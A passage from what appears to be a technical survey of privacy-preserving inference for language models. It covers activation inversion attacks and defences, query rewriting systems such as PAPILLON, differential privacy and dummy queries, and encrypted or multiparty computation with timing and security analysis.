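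The attack recovered text from three models that clients had fine-tuned for financial, medical or general questions. The recovered prompts and answers had an average BLEU score between 0.80 and 0.99. BLEU measures shared words and phrases, and a score of 1 means a perfect copy. The attack worked because both ends of the model were still close to the public weights after fine-tuning.

### Adding noise or removing parts of the activation

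The simplest defence is for the device to add random noise. Split-and-Denoise, a 2024 method, adds it to the embeddings and can provide a formal differential privacy guarantee. But whenever noise is added to a single query, a strong guarantee can make the answer useless. Tests with noise added to activations show a similar problem.

Fan and Wang compared noise with two ways of setting part of each activation to zero. Ordinary sparsification removes the smallest numbers. Their method, PriPert, removes the numbers whose loss should cause the largest error in an attacker's reconstruction of the input. For example, if a layer doubles one input and divides another by ten, an error of 0.1 in the first output becomes an error of 0.05 in the reconstructed input, while the same error in the second becomes an error of 1.

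The table gives results for Qwen3-0.6B on AlpacaEval. Another language model, GPT-4o, graded the answers from 0 to 4.

| Defence | Reconstructed tokens that were correct | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak noise (0.0001) | 99.8% | 3.16 |
| Moderate noise (0.1) | 94.5% | 2.64 |
| Strong noise (1) | 3.6% | 0.54 |
| Sparsification, half set to zero | 92.9% | 2.36 |
| PriPert, half set to zero | 37.3% | 2.92 |
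| PriPert, 90% set to zero | 3.5% | 2.34 |

Random noise either left the prompt readable or ruined the answer. PriPert did much better on this small model. But on Qwen3-30B, setting half of each activation to zero still left 47.8% of the reconstructed tokens correct. The graders' combined score for accuracy and completeness fell from 3.75 with the mildest setting to 2.73. PriPert took about 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on a powerful desktop graphics card, so it might be too slow on a phone.

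A server can see which numbers are zero, so an attacker who knew about PriPert could ignore them and match only the rest. Fan and Wang's attack doesn't quite do this, though they say it does because cosine distance is insensitive to zeros. Suppose the true activation is (3, 4) and the device sends (3, 0). A correct guess has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with what the server received, while a wrong guess that produces (3, 0) has a similarity of 1, so the attack favours the wrong guess. Comparing only the first number would not penalise the correct one. Without a test of an attack that ignores the zeros, PriPert's results apply only to an attacker who treats them as real activation values.

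### Training the device to discard private details

A defence can be trained to keep the information the server needs for its answer and discard what identifies the words. Noorbakhsh and colleagues insert a small network, called a privacy adapter, after each of the first four layers. In the version below, each adapter compresses the 4,096 numbers for a token to 256 and then expands them again. They train another network to recover the tokens, while training the adapters to prevent that recovery and still let the model predict the next word.

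The adapter must replace the activation, not just add a correction to it. If different activations still give different results after the correction, an attacker can in principle undo it. Noorbakhsh and colleagues saw this happen with adapters that only added corrections. The attacker network trained alongside the adapters recovered about 50% of tokens, but a new attacker trained on the finished system recovered more than 85%, because the adapters had hindered the first attacker without removing the information.

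A fair test therefore needs a new attacker trained on the protected activations. The table shows the share of tokens such an attacker recovered from LLaMA-2-7B, followed by the model's perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Defence | Medical notes | Legal cases | Airline reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1%, 17.3 | 94.7%, 10.0 | 88.4%, 32.9 |
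| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 68.7%, 21.4 | 89.4%, 12.3 | 76.4%, 46.0 |
| Gaussian noise, 0.5 | 26.7%, 4,222 | 56.2%, 903 | 17.2%, 2,537 |
| Laplace noise, 0.1 | 61.1%, 31.5 | 85.8%, 17.4 | 64.9%, 75.2 |
| Privacy adapters | 53.7%, 60.1 | 53.8%, 11.9 | 63.4%, 90.1 |

The adapters have a clear advantage only on the legal cases. On airline reviews, they leak almost as much as Laplace noise and have worse perplexity. Noorbakhsh and colleagues report a larger advantage in their own comparison, which lists 50.8% for the adapters on these reviews. Elsewhere, they report 50.8% for the network trained alongside the adapters and 63.4% for the new attacker.

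Even the better results leave more than half of the tokens readable. In one airline review, the attacker got the route wrong but recovered "Austral" from the airline's name, along with most of the comments about food and staff. The attackers knew about the defence, at least in that they trained on its output, so these tests are stronger evidence than the PriPert results.

Gu and colleagues report much lower leakage with ADMI, a defence for both ends of the model. It trains the device's layers to carry less information about the prompt and pushes the last layers away from their public weights. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, the average BLEU score fell below 0.08, and in the ninth it was 0.27. Answer quality usually changed little, though in one case it fell by 30%. But the attack used in the tests relies on the public weights being close to the client's, which ADMI prevents.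 The tests don't show how well an attacker would do after training on activations from the protected device.

Politis and Pappas tested a defence that mixes each activation with a decoy from earlier data, giving the real one three quarters of the weight. Their attacks reconstructed at most 1.5% of passages exactly, but recovered 83% to 91% of tokens. They also recovered about half to two thirds of the names and at least 94% of the numbers. The defence raised perplexity by 27% to 32%. The attacks did not account for the decoys, so an attacker who did might recover more.

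*LLM-Attack Suite* tested an attacker that takes the defence into account. The device compressed GPT-2's activations from 768 numbers per token to between 64 and 256. The attacker included the compression step in its search, looking for embeddings that would produce the same compressed message. It recovered between 19% and 69% of tokens on average, depending on how deep in the model the split was.

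None of these defences justifies treating activations as anonymous data. A split system keeps readable text out of the server's ordinary logs, which may protect against a careless employee, but an operator who stores the activations can attack them later with better methods. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that stored or transmitted activations should be subject to the same data-protection duties as the prompt, and this is the right standard for a public model without a well-tested defence.

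## Sending a rewritten query to a remote model

The device can send ordinary text that leaves out the private details, instead of turning the query into activations. In delegation, a small model on the device writes a new query, a larger remote model answers it, and the small model uses that answer to complete the original request. The server can read everything it receives, so privacy depends on what the new query leaves out.

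*PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal as getting an answer at least as good as the remote model's answer to the original query, while sending that model as few private details as possible.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose someone types this request into a laptop that runs a small model:

> I'm Dana Whitlock, account 4471-0926. Millford General is billing me $2,340 for an emergency MRI because my insurer, Northway, says nobody approved it in advance. I was 31 weeks pregnant and had suddenly lost feeling in one leg. I drive a school bus and I'm behind on my rent. Write a letter appealing the decision.

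The local model has to decide what to do with each detail.

| Detail | What the local model does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name, account number, hospital, insurer and amount | Replaces them with blanks | The finished letter needs them, but the remote model can write around them |
| Bus driver, behind on rent | Removes them | The appeal doesn't depend on them |
| Emergency MRI, refused for lack of approval | Keeps them | They are the subject of the appeal |
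| Loss of feeling in one leg | Keeps it | It shows why the scan couldn't wait |
| 31 weeks pregnant | Shortens it to "pregnant" | Pregnancy helps explain why doctors chose MRI over X-rays, but the exact week doesn't |

The laptop then sends the remote model this query: "Write a letter appealing a health insurer's refusal to pay for an emergency MRI. The insurer says the scan needed approval in advance. The patient was pregnant and had suddenly lost feeling in one leg. Leave blanks for names, amounts and reference numbers." The remote model returns a letter with blanks, and the local model fills them in from the original request.

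The remote provider still learns that somebody who was pregnant had an alarming symptom and is in dispute with an insurer. If Dana has signed in to the service under her own name, the provider can link this to her, however carefully the local model rewrote the text. The letter may also be worse, because a large model might have information about Northway's appeal procedure but can't use it unless the query identifies the insurer.

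### PAPILLON's results on real queries

PAPILLON uses one local model to write the new query and to complete the answer, with separate instructions for each step. An automatic search tried many wordings of these instructions and kept those that scored best, without changing the model's weights.

For test data, Li and colleagues built PUPA, a set of 901 queries that people had sent to ChatGPT or GPT-4. The queries include job and visa applications, financial and company information, and quoted emails, and each query contains about three private details. The researchers used 237 of the queries for the final test.

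Another language model judged quality by comparing each answer with the one the user had originally received. It compared each pair once in each order, because such judges can favour whichever answer comes first. An answer passed if the judge found it at least as good as the original, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. Leakage is the share of a query's private details that appear in the rewritten version, averaged over all queries.

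| Set-up | Answers that passed | Private details sent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with the original query | 88.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini with the details blacked out | 77.2% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B alone on the device | 81.5% | None |
| PAPILLON, combining the two models | 85.5% | 7.5% |

PAPILLON kept most of the remote model's quality, but the local model alone scored only four percentage points lower, a difference of about nine queries out of 237. Redacting the private details and sending the query to the remote model gave worse answers than using the local model alone. That comparison is somewhat unfair to redaction, because no local model put the names back into the answers. Redaction's 0% leakage was also guaranteed, because the researchers used the redacted words as their list of private details.

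An average leakage of 7.5% could affect many users. If every query contained three private details, that average could mean that 7.5% of queries leak all three or that 22.5% leak one each.

Results varied greatly with the choice of local model. With a one-billion-weight Llama, only 58.0% of answers passed and 39.3% of the private details leaked. Mistral-Small, with 22 billion weights, matched the quality of the best system but leaked 27.4% of the details. It protected people's names more reliably than nationalities or company names, and it protected details less reliably when the user asked it to work on a text about someone else, such as by translating it.

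The scores are approximate. When people checked samples of the judge's verdicts, they agreed with 86% of its leakage verdicts but only 65% to 71% of its quality verdicts. PUPA also covers only explicit details in single queries, so the 7.5% doesn't include details that someone could infer from the rest of the text, such as a medical condition.

### Sending only what the task needs

Ordinary redaction removes information by type. Rampart, a US government tool (Groot and Coristine, 2026, *Introducing Rampart*), runs in the browser. It uses fixed patterns to find identity numbers and a small model to find names and street addresses. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a larger model for the same purpose.

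The same detail can be necessary in one request and irrelevant in another. In *Need to Know*, Huang, Cao and Yang (2026) give the example of a peanut allergy, which matters when someone asks for hiking snacks but not when they ask for a program to rename files. They base their approach on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether a flow of information suits its context. They apply this theory as a rule that the device should send a sensitive detail only if the remote model needs it for the task.

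They trained a three-billion-weight model to rewrite queries this way. During training, a rewrite scored −1 if it contained any sensitive detail that the task didn't need. Otherwise, its score rose with the share of necessary details it kept and fell if it was too long. Without the penalty for leaks, the share of everyday requests that leaked something rose from 8.0% to 49.7%. Without the reward for keeping necessary details, the share of those details kept in medical questions fell from 71.0% to 29.9%.

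The table compares the new rewriter with PAPILLON and with Presidio, Microsoft's redaction tool. GPT-4o was the remote model. Qwen-2.5-7B completed the answers locally, except with Presidio, where GPT-4o's answer was final. "Leaky" means that a rewrite contained at least one unnecessary sensitive detail. For everyday requests, quality is the share of answers judged at least as good as GPT-4o's answer to the original query.

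| Method | Everyday requests: leaky | Everyday requests: quality | Medical exam questions: leaky | Medical exam questions: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original query to GPT-4o | All | Reference | All | 79.5% |
| Local model only | None | 89.9% | None | 47.3% |
| Presidio | 89.6% | 89.2% | 1.8% | 64.2% |
| PAPILLON | 6.9% | 93.5% | 55.0% | 59.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | 8.0% | 95.3% | 4.2% | 62.0% |

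For everyday requests, the case against redaction by type is strong, because Presidio left in unnecessary details nine times out of ten. On the medical questions, however, Presidio leaked the least and scored the highest of the protected methods. With Llama-3.1-8B as the local model, the new rewriter scored slightly higher, at 66.7%, but that is still nearly 13 points below GPT-4o with the original question.

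These leak rates come from matching words and close paraphrases. Huang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini to look for subtler leaks, and it found at least one in 68.4% of the new rewriter's queries, 76.4% of PAPILLON's and 86.2% of Presidio's. For the new rewriter, the most common kind was a combination of clues that could identify someone. GPT-4o-mini may have counted some details that the task needed, but the leak rate depends heavily on the definition of a leak, rising from 8% with matching to 68% with GPT-4o-mini.

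Rewriting can also add false information. In 6.6% of cases the new rewriter introduced a sensitive detail that the user hadn't mentioned, and PAPILLON did so in 9.2%. For example, rewriting a medical question about a child who had suddenly turned pale added the detail that the child had a pet Chihuahua.

The device can't simply omit the details a task needs, but in calculations it can disguise them. *ReCast* (2026) describes a recent method that changes the topic and the numbers of a problem, asks the remote model for a program, and runs the program locally on the real numbers. Suppose Dana's insurer agrees to cover the scan, and she must pay the first $500 of the $2,340 and 20% of the rest. Her laptop could ask about a $900 car repair for which the customer pays the first $100 and 10% of the rest. The remote model returns a formula:

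customer's share = first part + rate × (total − first part)

With the real figures, this gives 500 + 0.2 × 1,840 = $868. The remote model receives neither the amount of the bill nor the fact that it was medical. The method suits questions whose answer is a formula, but it wouldn't help with the appeal letter, which depends on the medical facts.

### Estimating how many people fit a description

A query with no names can still identify one person. Suppose the laptop had removed Dana's name but left in her town and her job. If Millford has 20,000 people and 1% are pregnant, 200 people fit. If 0.2% of those drive a school bus, the expected number is 0.4, so Dana is probably the only one. If the laptop had also removed the town, the same percentages would leave 6,000 people in a country of 300 million. Removing the job as well would leave 3 million, though the symptom and the refused scan would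 narrow the group.

The number of people who fit the personal details in a query is called k, and a larger k gives more anonymity. In *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026) added an estimate of k to PAPILLON. A language model lists the personal details in the rewritten query, estimates the share of people who have each detail among those who have the previous ones, and multiplies all the shares together and by the population size. The researchers then searched for instructions that would improve both answer quality and k. They used 166 real queries in which people had revealed personal information, and tested the result on PUPA.

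With a three-billion-weight Llama, quality rose from 54.2% to 67.4% and direct leakage fell from 29.1% to 11.0%. But leakage rose for four of the six local models, reaching 66.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B, probably because the search didn't penalise leakage. The scores for k hardly moved. Most were already around 95 out of 100, or about 150 million people on the logarithmic scale used. One likely reason is that the system assumed a population of 400 million when it couldn't estimate one.

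The estimates also come from what a language model learned about populations in training, and Li, Yu and Hirschberg did not check them against real statistics. The estimates could help warn someone that a query is too specific, but a company shouldn't promise its users any particular k based on them.

### Adding noise to the words

Delegation has no formal privacy guarantee because it relies on the local model's judgement. Local differential privacy provides one by having the device randomise its message before sending it. For any two queries, the probability of sending a given message can differ by at most a factor of e^ε. This is the same limit used in training, applied to single queries.

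One method is randomised response, which Gaikwad (2025) applies to names, dates and similar details in *AVEC*. The device usually replaces the true word with another from a list. If the list has m words, the device keeps the true word with probability e^ε / (e^ε + m − 1) and otherwise picks one of the others with equal probability. The same expression limits how often a reply to a noisy query can be right.

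| ε for each word | True diagnosis survives, from a list of 100 | True word survives, from a vocabulary of 32,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.008% |
| 3 | 16.9% | 0.06% |
| 8 | 96.8% | 8.5% |
| 12 | 99.9% | 83.6% |

Randomising a name does little harm, because the local model can put the right name back. Randomising every word at ε = 3 would leave about one word in 1,600 unchanged, and the remote model would receive nonsense. Even that setting gives the query as a whole weak protection, because the privacy losses add up to a total ε of 60 for a 20-word query.

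Many systems for text therefore use a weaker guarantee that depends on distance. They add noise to each word's embedding, and the limit becomes e^(ε × d), where d is the distance between the two embeddings. Suppose "leg" is at 3, "arm" at 3.4 and "mortgage" at 9 on a single scale. With ε = 1, a message can be at most 1.5 times as likely to come from "leg" as from "arm", but up to about 400 times as likely to come from "leg" as from "mortgage". The noise can conceal which limb Dana lost feeling in without concealing that she has a medical problem. Values of ε under this definition aren't comparable with those under the ordinary one, because the protection also depends on how far apart the embeddings are.

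### Hiding the real query among dummies

*Ask in the Crowd* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) combines this kind of noise with dummy queries. In its example, someone asks about the highest salary for an embedded developer in the car industry with seven years' experience. The device keeps the opening of the question, and a small local model writes alternative endings about people such as a systems engineer in Bangalore or a firmware engineer in China. The device adds noise to all the versions, shuffles them and sends them together. The server answers every one, and the device keeps the answer to the real query.

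Shuffling normally strengthens privacy by mixing reports from many users, so the server can't tell who sent which. Here, one user's device has to generate all the reports. The table shows how a Llama model's perplexity changes when the dummies replace the entire text. Lower perplexity is better, and the unprotected text scored 14.8.

| Stated ε | Noise only | With 9 dummies | With 39 dummies |
|---|---|---|---|
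| 1.5 | 747.6 | 745.6 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 63.1 | 16.2 | 14.9 |
| 3 | 16.3 | 14.8 | 14.7 |

The first column shows how quickly stronger noise damages text. The other columns improve because they use less noise, on the theory that shuffling makes up for the lost privacy. But the proof relies on an earlier result that applies only if the batch contains at least 16 × e^ε × ln(2/δ) queries. For ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, that is about 3,900 queries, while the experiments used at most 49 dummies. The proof therefore doesn't justify the reduction in noise, and the true privacy loss may be higher than stated.

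At ε = 3, the text contained hardly any noise. When the device converted the noisy embeddings back into words for an ordinary chat service, only 18 of 20,199 tokens in a set of film reviews changed. It is therefore unsurprising that a 32-billion-weight model answered 72.6% of real users' factual questions correctly both with and without the protection. Competing methods scored between 21% and 44%, but Liu and colleagues had adapted those methods and left out some of the training, so the original versions might do better.

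With so little noise, privacy depends mainly on whether the server can pick out the real query. GPT-4o-mini picked it from a group of ten 20% of the time, twice the rate of guessing, and from a group of twenty 13% of the time. A stronger model might do better. Dummies also don't hide anything in the opening of the query, because every version contains it. The method splits each query at a fixed point without checking where the private details are.

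Answering the dummies takes extra computation. Processing a 1,024-token query took 175 milliseconds alone and 3,868 milliseconds with 24 dummies. When the query and the dummies shared an opening that made up 80% of the text, processing that opening only once cut the time to 1,003 milliseconds, but the dummies then hid only the remaining 20%.

### Products that divide a task

On 1 September 2026, the AI company Perplexity launched a hybrid version of Computer, its software agent, for Apple Macs. *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026) describes how it works. A cloud model divides a job into parts. It sends web research and difficult reasoning to other cloud models, and work on private files to a model on the user's Mac. Before anything leaves the Mac, a detector called the Privacy Gate checks for names, addresses, account numbers and secrets. If it finds any, the user chooses whether to share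 that part of the job or run it on the Mac.

In PAPILLON the local model controls the process, whereas here the cloud model makes the plan, so it must receive enough of the request to do so. Perplexity also has a version called Portable Computer, which starts locally and passes work to the cloud with the user's permission, according to Voorhees (2026) in *Perplexity Introduces ‘Hybrid Compute’ for Computer Agent on Apple Silicon Macs*.

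Perplexity says that no text processed in the local part of a task goes to the cloud. In one demonstration, a lawyer's agent updated a brief using confidential case files while a cloud agent searched public case law, and the company says the files never left the Mac. Both claims come from a press briefing. The demonstrations show that the system can split a task between the device and the cloud, but they don't measure how often the Privacy Gate misses private data.

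Monitoring a Mac's network traffic would help to check whether files leave it. It is harder to tell whether the outgoing text is safe. In the lawyer's case, Perplexity says the agent sent out only anonymised legal questions, but a precise question can reveal a client's strategy without naming anyone. The gate's listed targets are also mostly direct identifiers, so a query like Dana's that mentions only her town, pregnancy and job might pass.

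Nuñez reports that Perplexity recommends its own version of Qwen3.6 as the local model. At five bits per weight, its 35 billion weights would need about 22 GB of memory. Someone whose Mac has less memory could use Gemma E4B instead, but might then have more reason to send work to the cloud.

### How failures show

Anyone judging a system that rewrites or routes queries can test for these failures using invented people.

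| Failure | How it shows | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| The router or rewriter misjudges what is sensitive | Private details appear in the outgoing text | Plant invented details in test requests and search for them in what the device sends |
| Context identifies the person | The text contains no names, but very few people fit it | Give the outgoing text to a strong model and ask it who the sender might be |
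| Repeated queries add up | Each query looks harmless, but together they describe one person | Do the same with a month of outgoing queries |
| The answer loses quality | It is vague, contains wrong details or answers a different question | Compare it with the local model's own answer and with the remote model's answer to the original |

Detectors can miss a lot of private data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Opami founder says ‘your business is none of AI’s business’* that, on a benchmark made by the Lisbon company Opami, Google's detector missed 59.5% of private data and even Opami's own missed 8.3%. Because Opami made the benchmark, the results are weak evidence that its detector is the best.

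A router's choice of where to send a query can reveal private information even when the choice is correct. Suppose Dana's laptop always answers health questions locally and sends everything else to the cloud. Someone who can see that she asked a question and that nothing left the laptop can guess that it was about her health. Gaikwad proves that no fixed routing rule can satisfy differential privacy if changing one private detail can change where the query goes. To satisfy it, the device would have to make some of its routing decisions at random. Gaikwad tested the wider system only in simulation, but the proof doesn't depend on those tests.

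Repeated queries weaken the protection from noise, as they do with rewriting. If Dana's device randomises her diagnosis among 100 possibilities at ε = 3, each query has a 16.9% chance of containing the true one. Over 20 queries, the true diagnosis would appear about 3.4 times on average and any particular wrong one about 0.17 times, so the server could probably identify it. Reusing the first random replacement would prevent this, but there would be an 83% chance that every query contained the same wrong diagnosis. The tests of PAPILLON, the task-based rewriter and the dummy queries treated each query separately, so their leak rates don't measure what a provider could learn from a long conversation.

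The loss of quality depends on whether the task needs the names. Rijo (2026), in *Anonymizing prompts cuts OpenAI's GPT-4o mini retrieval score by 60%*, reports that masking personal data reduced the model's score from 0.80 to 0.32 when it had to answer from retrieved documents. This is probably because names help connect a question to the right document. Across 11 benchmarks, Qwen2.5-72B lost an average of 6.9 points. Removing the details did more damage than replacing them with tags, which show what kind of information is missing. Rewriting can also fail more obviously, as when a user asked for help rewriting an email and PAPILLON sent the remote model a question about cheap ways to travel.

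## Computing on an encrypted query

Unlike rewriting, cryptography can hide the whole query from whoever runs the model. In secure multiparty computation, the device splits the query into random-looking shares and sends them to separate parties, which compute on them together. With homomorphic encryption, a single server computes on the encrypted query and returns an encrypted answer that only the device can read. Both methods work on today's language models, but they are thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

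### Splitting the query into shares

Suppose a small health model takes hours of sleep and cups of coffee as inputs, and its first layer computes

z = 2 × sleep + 5 × coffee + 1

The user slept 4 hours and drank 3 cups, so z should be 24. The device works modulo 100, as in the secure aggregation example. For each number, it sends server 1 a random share and server 2 the number minus that share.

| | Sleep | Coffee | Output of the layer |
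|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | 61 | 18 | 2 × 61 + 5 × 18 + 1 = 213, or 13 |
| Server 2 | 43 | 85 | 2 × 43 + 5 × 85 = 511, or 11 |
| Sum modulo 100 | 4 | 3 | 24 |

Only server 1 adds the 1. Each server's shares are random numbers that reveal nothing about the query on their own, but the two servers could recover it by pooling their shares, so the user has to trust them not to collude.

The servers didn't need to communicate for this layer, because both knew its weights. They would need to communicate to square z. Squaring the shares separately gives 169 + 121 = 290, or 90, while the right answer is 24² = 576, or 76. The missing term is 2 × 13 × 11, which depends on both shares. The servers can compute it by exchanging masked values, but this takes a round of messages. Checking whether a number is negative, as ReLU does, takes many rounds because the servers have to work through its bits.

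### Encrypting the query for one server

Homomorphic encryption relies on small deliberate errors. Suppose the device's secret key is 7. To encrypt 3, the device multiplies it by 100 and adds an error of 2, which gives 302. It then picks a random number, 58, and sends 58 together with 58 × 7 + 302 = 708. To encrypt 4, it might use an error of −3, which gives 397, and the random number 91, and send 91 together with 91 × 7 + 397 = 1,034.

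The server adds the two pairs to get 149 and 1,742. The device subtracts 149 × 7 from 1,742, which leaves 699, then rounds to 700 and divides by 100 to get 7. The server has added 3 and 4 without learning either number. Without the errors, anyone who knew a few encrypted values could find the key with simple algebra. Finding it despite the errors is the learning with errors problem, which is extremely hard when the key is a long list of numbers.

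Multiplication is more complicated, but it turns the hidden values into 302 × 397 = 119,894, which represents 12 at a scale of 10,000 instead of 100. The server divides by 100 to restore the scale. This also shrinks the modulus, the number at which the arithmetic wraps around, so a ciphertext supports only a limited number of successive multiplications, called levels. When the levels run out, the server must refresh the ciphertext by bootstrapping, which in effect decrypts it under a further layer of encryption.

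Most encrypted language models use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext. With the settings used in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026), a ciphertext has 13 levels between bootstraps. Each bootstrap took 368 milliseconds, about a thousand times as long as a multiplication, on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

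### Why transformers are expensive

A transformer has dozens of layers, so its multiplications soon use up the levels. It also needs operations that CKKS can't perform directly. Softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, uses exponentials and division. Normalisation divides by a square root, and activation functions such as SiLU also use exponentials. The server has to replace all of these with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication.

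A polynomial is accurate only over a limited range, and a wider range requires more multiplications. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), whose system Themis runs the language model Llama-3-8B on encrypted text, keep the range small for softmax by starting with scaled-down scores and then repeatedly doubling them:

softmax(2x)ᵢ = softmax(x)ᵢ² / Σⱼ softmax(x)ⱼ²

If the proportions are 0.25 and 0.75, their squares are 0.0625 and 0.5625. Dividing each by their sum, 0.625, gives 0.1 and 0.9, the proportions that softmax gives when the scores are doubled. Each doubling still needs another polynomial for the division.

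Fan and colleagues set the ranges by running the model on sample text and adding a safety margin. An unusual query could still fall outside those ranges and produce a wrong answer, and the server couldn't detect this.

Multiparty systems handle these functions by exchanging more messages or by changing the model. MPCFormer (2023) trained a model with functions that are easier to compute to imitate the original, according to *SharedRequest* (2026). Hybrid systems use homomorphic encryption for the matrix multiplications and shares for the rest. One such system, *EncFormer* (2026), ran BERT-base, a small model for classifying text, 1.9 to 3.5 times faster than homomorphic encryption alone on comparable software. However, the user's device has to take part throughout the computation.

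### From handwritten digits to Llama

CryptoNets, a Microsoft system from 2016, classified encrypted images of handwritten digits. A run took about 250 seconds on one PC and could process 4,096 images. PUMA, a multiparty system from 2023, needed about five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B. The table shows results from three 2026 studies that used homomorphic encryption alone. The last column is a rough estimate based on how quickly the hardware can read the model's weights.

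| Study | Model | Task | Hardware | Encrypted | Unencrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | One pass over a 128-token prompt | One H100 | 366 s | About 0.01 s |
| Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir* | Llama-3-8B | Each generated token | A100 | Under 100 s | About 0.01 s |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small, 124 million weights | Processing the prompt | One H100 | 4,630 s | Under 0.01 s |
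| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | Each generated token | One H100 | 544 s | Under 0.01 s |

At 100 seconds per token, a 200-token answer would take five and a half hours, but progress has been fast. An earlier method, THOR, took 1,652 seconds on the task that Fan and colleagues completed in 366 seconds. Much of their improvement came from arranging the numbers within ciphertexts so that the server could reuse its encoded weights.

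GPT-2 took longer per token than a model more than 60 times its size. One difference between the two systems is that Kanpak and Unat's server also chooses each token, without learning which one. It computes an encrypted list with a 1 for the chosen word and a 0 for every other word, then multiplies the list by the embedding table. In the three-word vocabulary from the split-inference example, (0, 1, 0) times the embeddings (1, 3, 4) gives 3, the embedding of "rash".

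That explains little of the gap, because letting the user's device choose the tokens would save only 2.2% of the server's time. It would also keep the device online for 4.72 hours to generate 16 tokens. The number of bootstraps probably matters more. Kanpak and Unat needed 1,072 per token, which took about 395 of the 544 seconds, while Yu and colleagues fit more intermediate results into each ciphertext. In Kanpak and Unat's tests, using two or four processors cut the time for another small model by only 11% to 13%. *TurboFHE* (2026) describes software that plans how to divide such work among several processors.

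The encrypted query is also large. A CKKS ciphertext consists of two polynomials, and with the settings of Yu and colleagues each has 65,536 coefficients of 1,763 bits:

2 × 65,536 × 1,763 / 8 ≈ 29 million bytes

Each ciphertext can hold 32,768 numbers, enough for eight Llama-3-8B tokens at 4,096 numbers each. A 128-token prompt would take 16 ciphertexts, or about 460 MB, compared with less than 400 bytes as token IDs. The device could send smaller ciphertexts with fewer levels, but it must also send the server large keys for bootstrapping and other operations.

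Because of this overhead, encrypted language models currently have only narrow uses. A good laptop can run Llama-3-8B from a file of about 5 GB, which is faster and keeps the query on the device. Encryption makes more sense when the model's owner won't release the weights, when the model is much smaller than a language model, or when the user can wait hours for a short answer.

### Whether the 2026 attacks affect the encryption

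The security of CKKS relies on Ring-LWE, a structured version of the learning with errors problem. CKKS is a form of lattice cryptography, like ML-KEM, a US standard for protecting internet connections against future quantum computers. Several results in 2026 weakened the case for structured lattices, but none makes it practical to decrypt a query without the key.

Some homomorphic encryption schemes use sparse keys, which consist mostly of zeros. *Careful with the Ring* (Hou and Jiang, 2026) presents an attack on these keys that runs on ordinary computers and puts 12 of 16 published parameter sets below their target of 128-bit security, meaning about 2¹²⁸ operations to break. The attack improves on earlier ones by at most 13 bits, so a scheme that had just met the target would still take about 2¹¹⁵ operations to break. Designers can restore the margin with more conservative settings, which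 make the scheme somewhat slower.

In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some Ring-LWE problems. Its running time grows much more slowly with problem size than that of earlier attacks. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, says that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-KEM this way. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises organisations that use the standards to do nothing for now.

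That reassurance applies only partly to homomorphic encryption. The new algorithm's advantage grows with the ring degree, the number of coefficients in each polynomial, which is 256 in ML-KEM and 65,536 in the language-model systems above. CIRG did not estimate how hard those systems would be to attack, and its formula leaves out factors too large to ignore. For a fixed number of polynomials, the formula gives a running time of n^O(log n), where n is the ring degree. Taking the exponent as exactly log₂ n would give 2⁶⁴ operations at n = 256, which is far from the estimate for ML-KEM.

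Another kind of attack runs on ordinary computers and follows from OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Smart (2026) used ChatGPT to derive one version in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, but this version would beat existing attacks only on astronomically large problems. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in other cryptography that protects the internet. They said these weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and don't affect the post-quantum standards.

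A server can store an encrypted query and wait for a better attack, so a query that must stay secret for decades needs a large security margin. Published timings may be based on parameters with different margins. Fan and colleagues use the same ring degree as Yu and colleagues but a modulus of about 2,200 bits instead of 1,763, and a larger modulus is easier to attack, other things being equal. Simple additive shares don't depend on lattices, though many multiparty protocols use homomorphic encryption for some steps.

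### Asking several private models at once

Hospitals that can't share their patients' records may also be unwilling to share the models they trained on them. In federated inference, the models stay fixed and their owners combine them to answer one query at a time. *Federated Inference* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2026) sets three confidentiality conditions: nobody else sees the query, each model's weights stay private to its owner, and only the combined answer is revealed, not the intermediate results or any single model's prediction.

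In FedSEI, each organisation splits its model into additive shares, one for each participant, and the organisation making a query splits the query in the same way. Together they use the shares to run every model on the query and take a weighted average of the predictions. If any participant drops out, there is no answer. With five participants, even four who pool their shares can't recover the fifth's model or query. This guarantee depends on everyone following the protocol, and it covers only queries from participants. A patient who sent a query from outside would have to trust that the organisations weren't all colluding, unless the patient's own device joined the computation.

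Because the weights are now secret too, even a linear layer requires communication. Seo and colleagues timed two image classifiers, LeNet and the larger ResNet-18, with three participants on small rented servers.

| Location of the servers | LeNet, one model | LeNet, three models | ResNet-18, one model | ResNet-18, three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One data-centre zone in Stockholm | 0.31 s | 0.96 s | 6.2 s | 18.5 s |
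| London, Paris and Stockholm | 9.1 s | 27.9 s | 43.9 s | 131 s |
| Seoul and Stockholm | 72.7 s | 218 s | 310 s | 933 s |
| South Africa, Sweden and South Korea | 83.6 s | 263 s | 366 s | 1,086 s |

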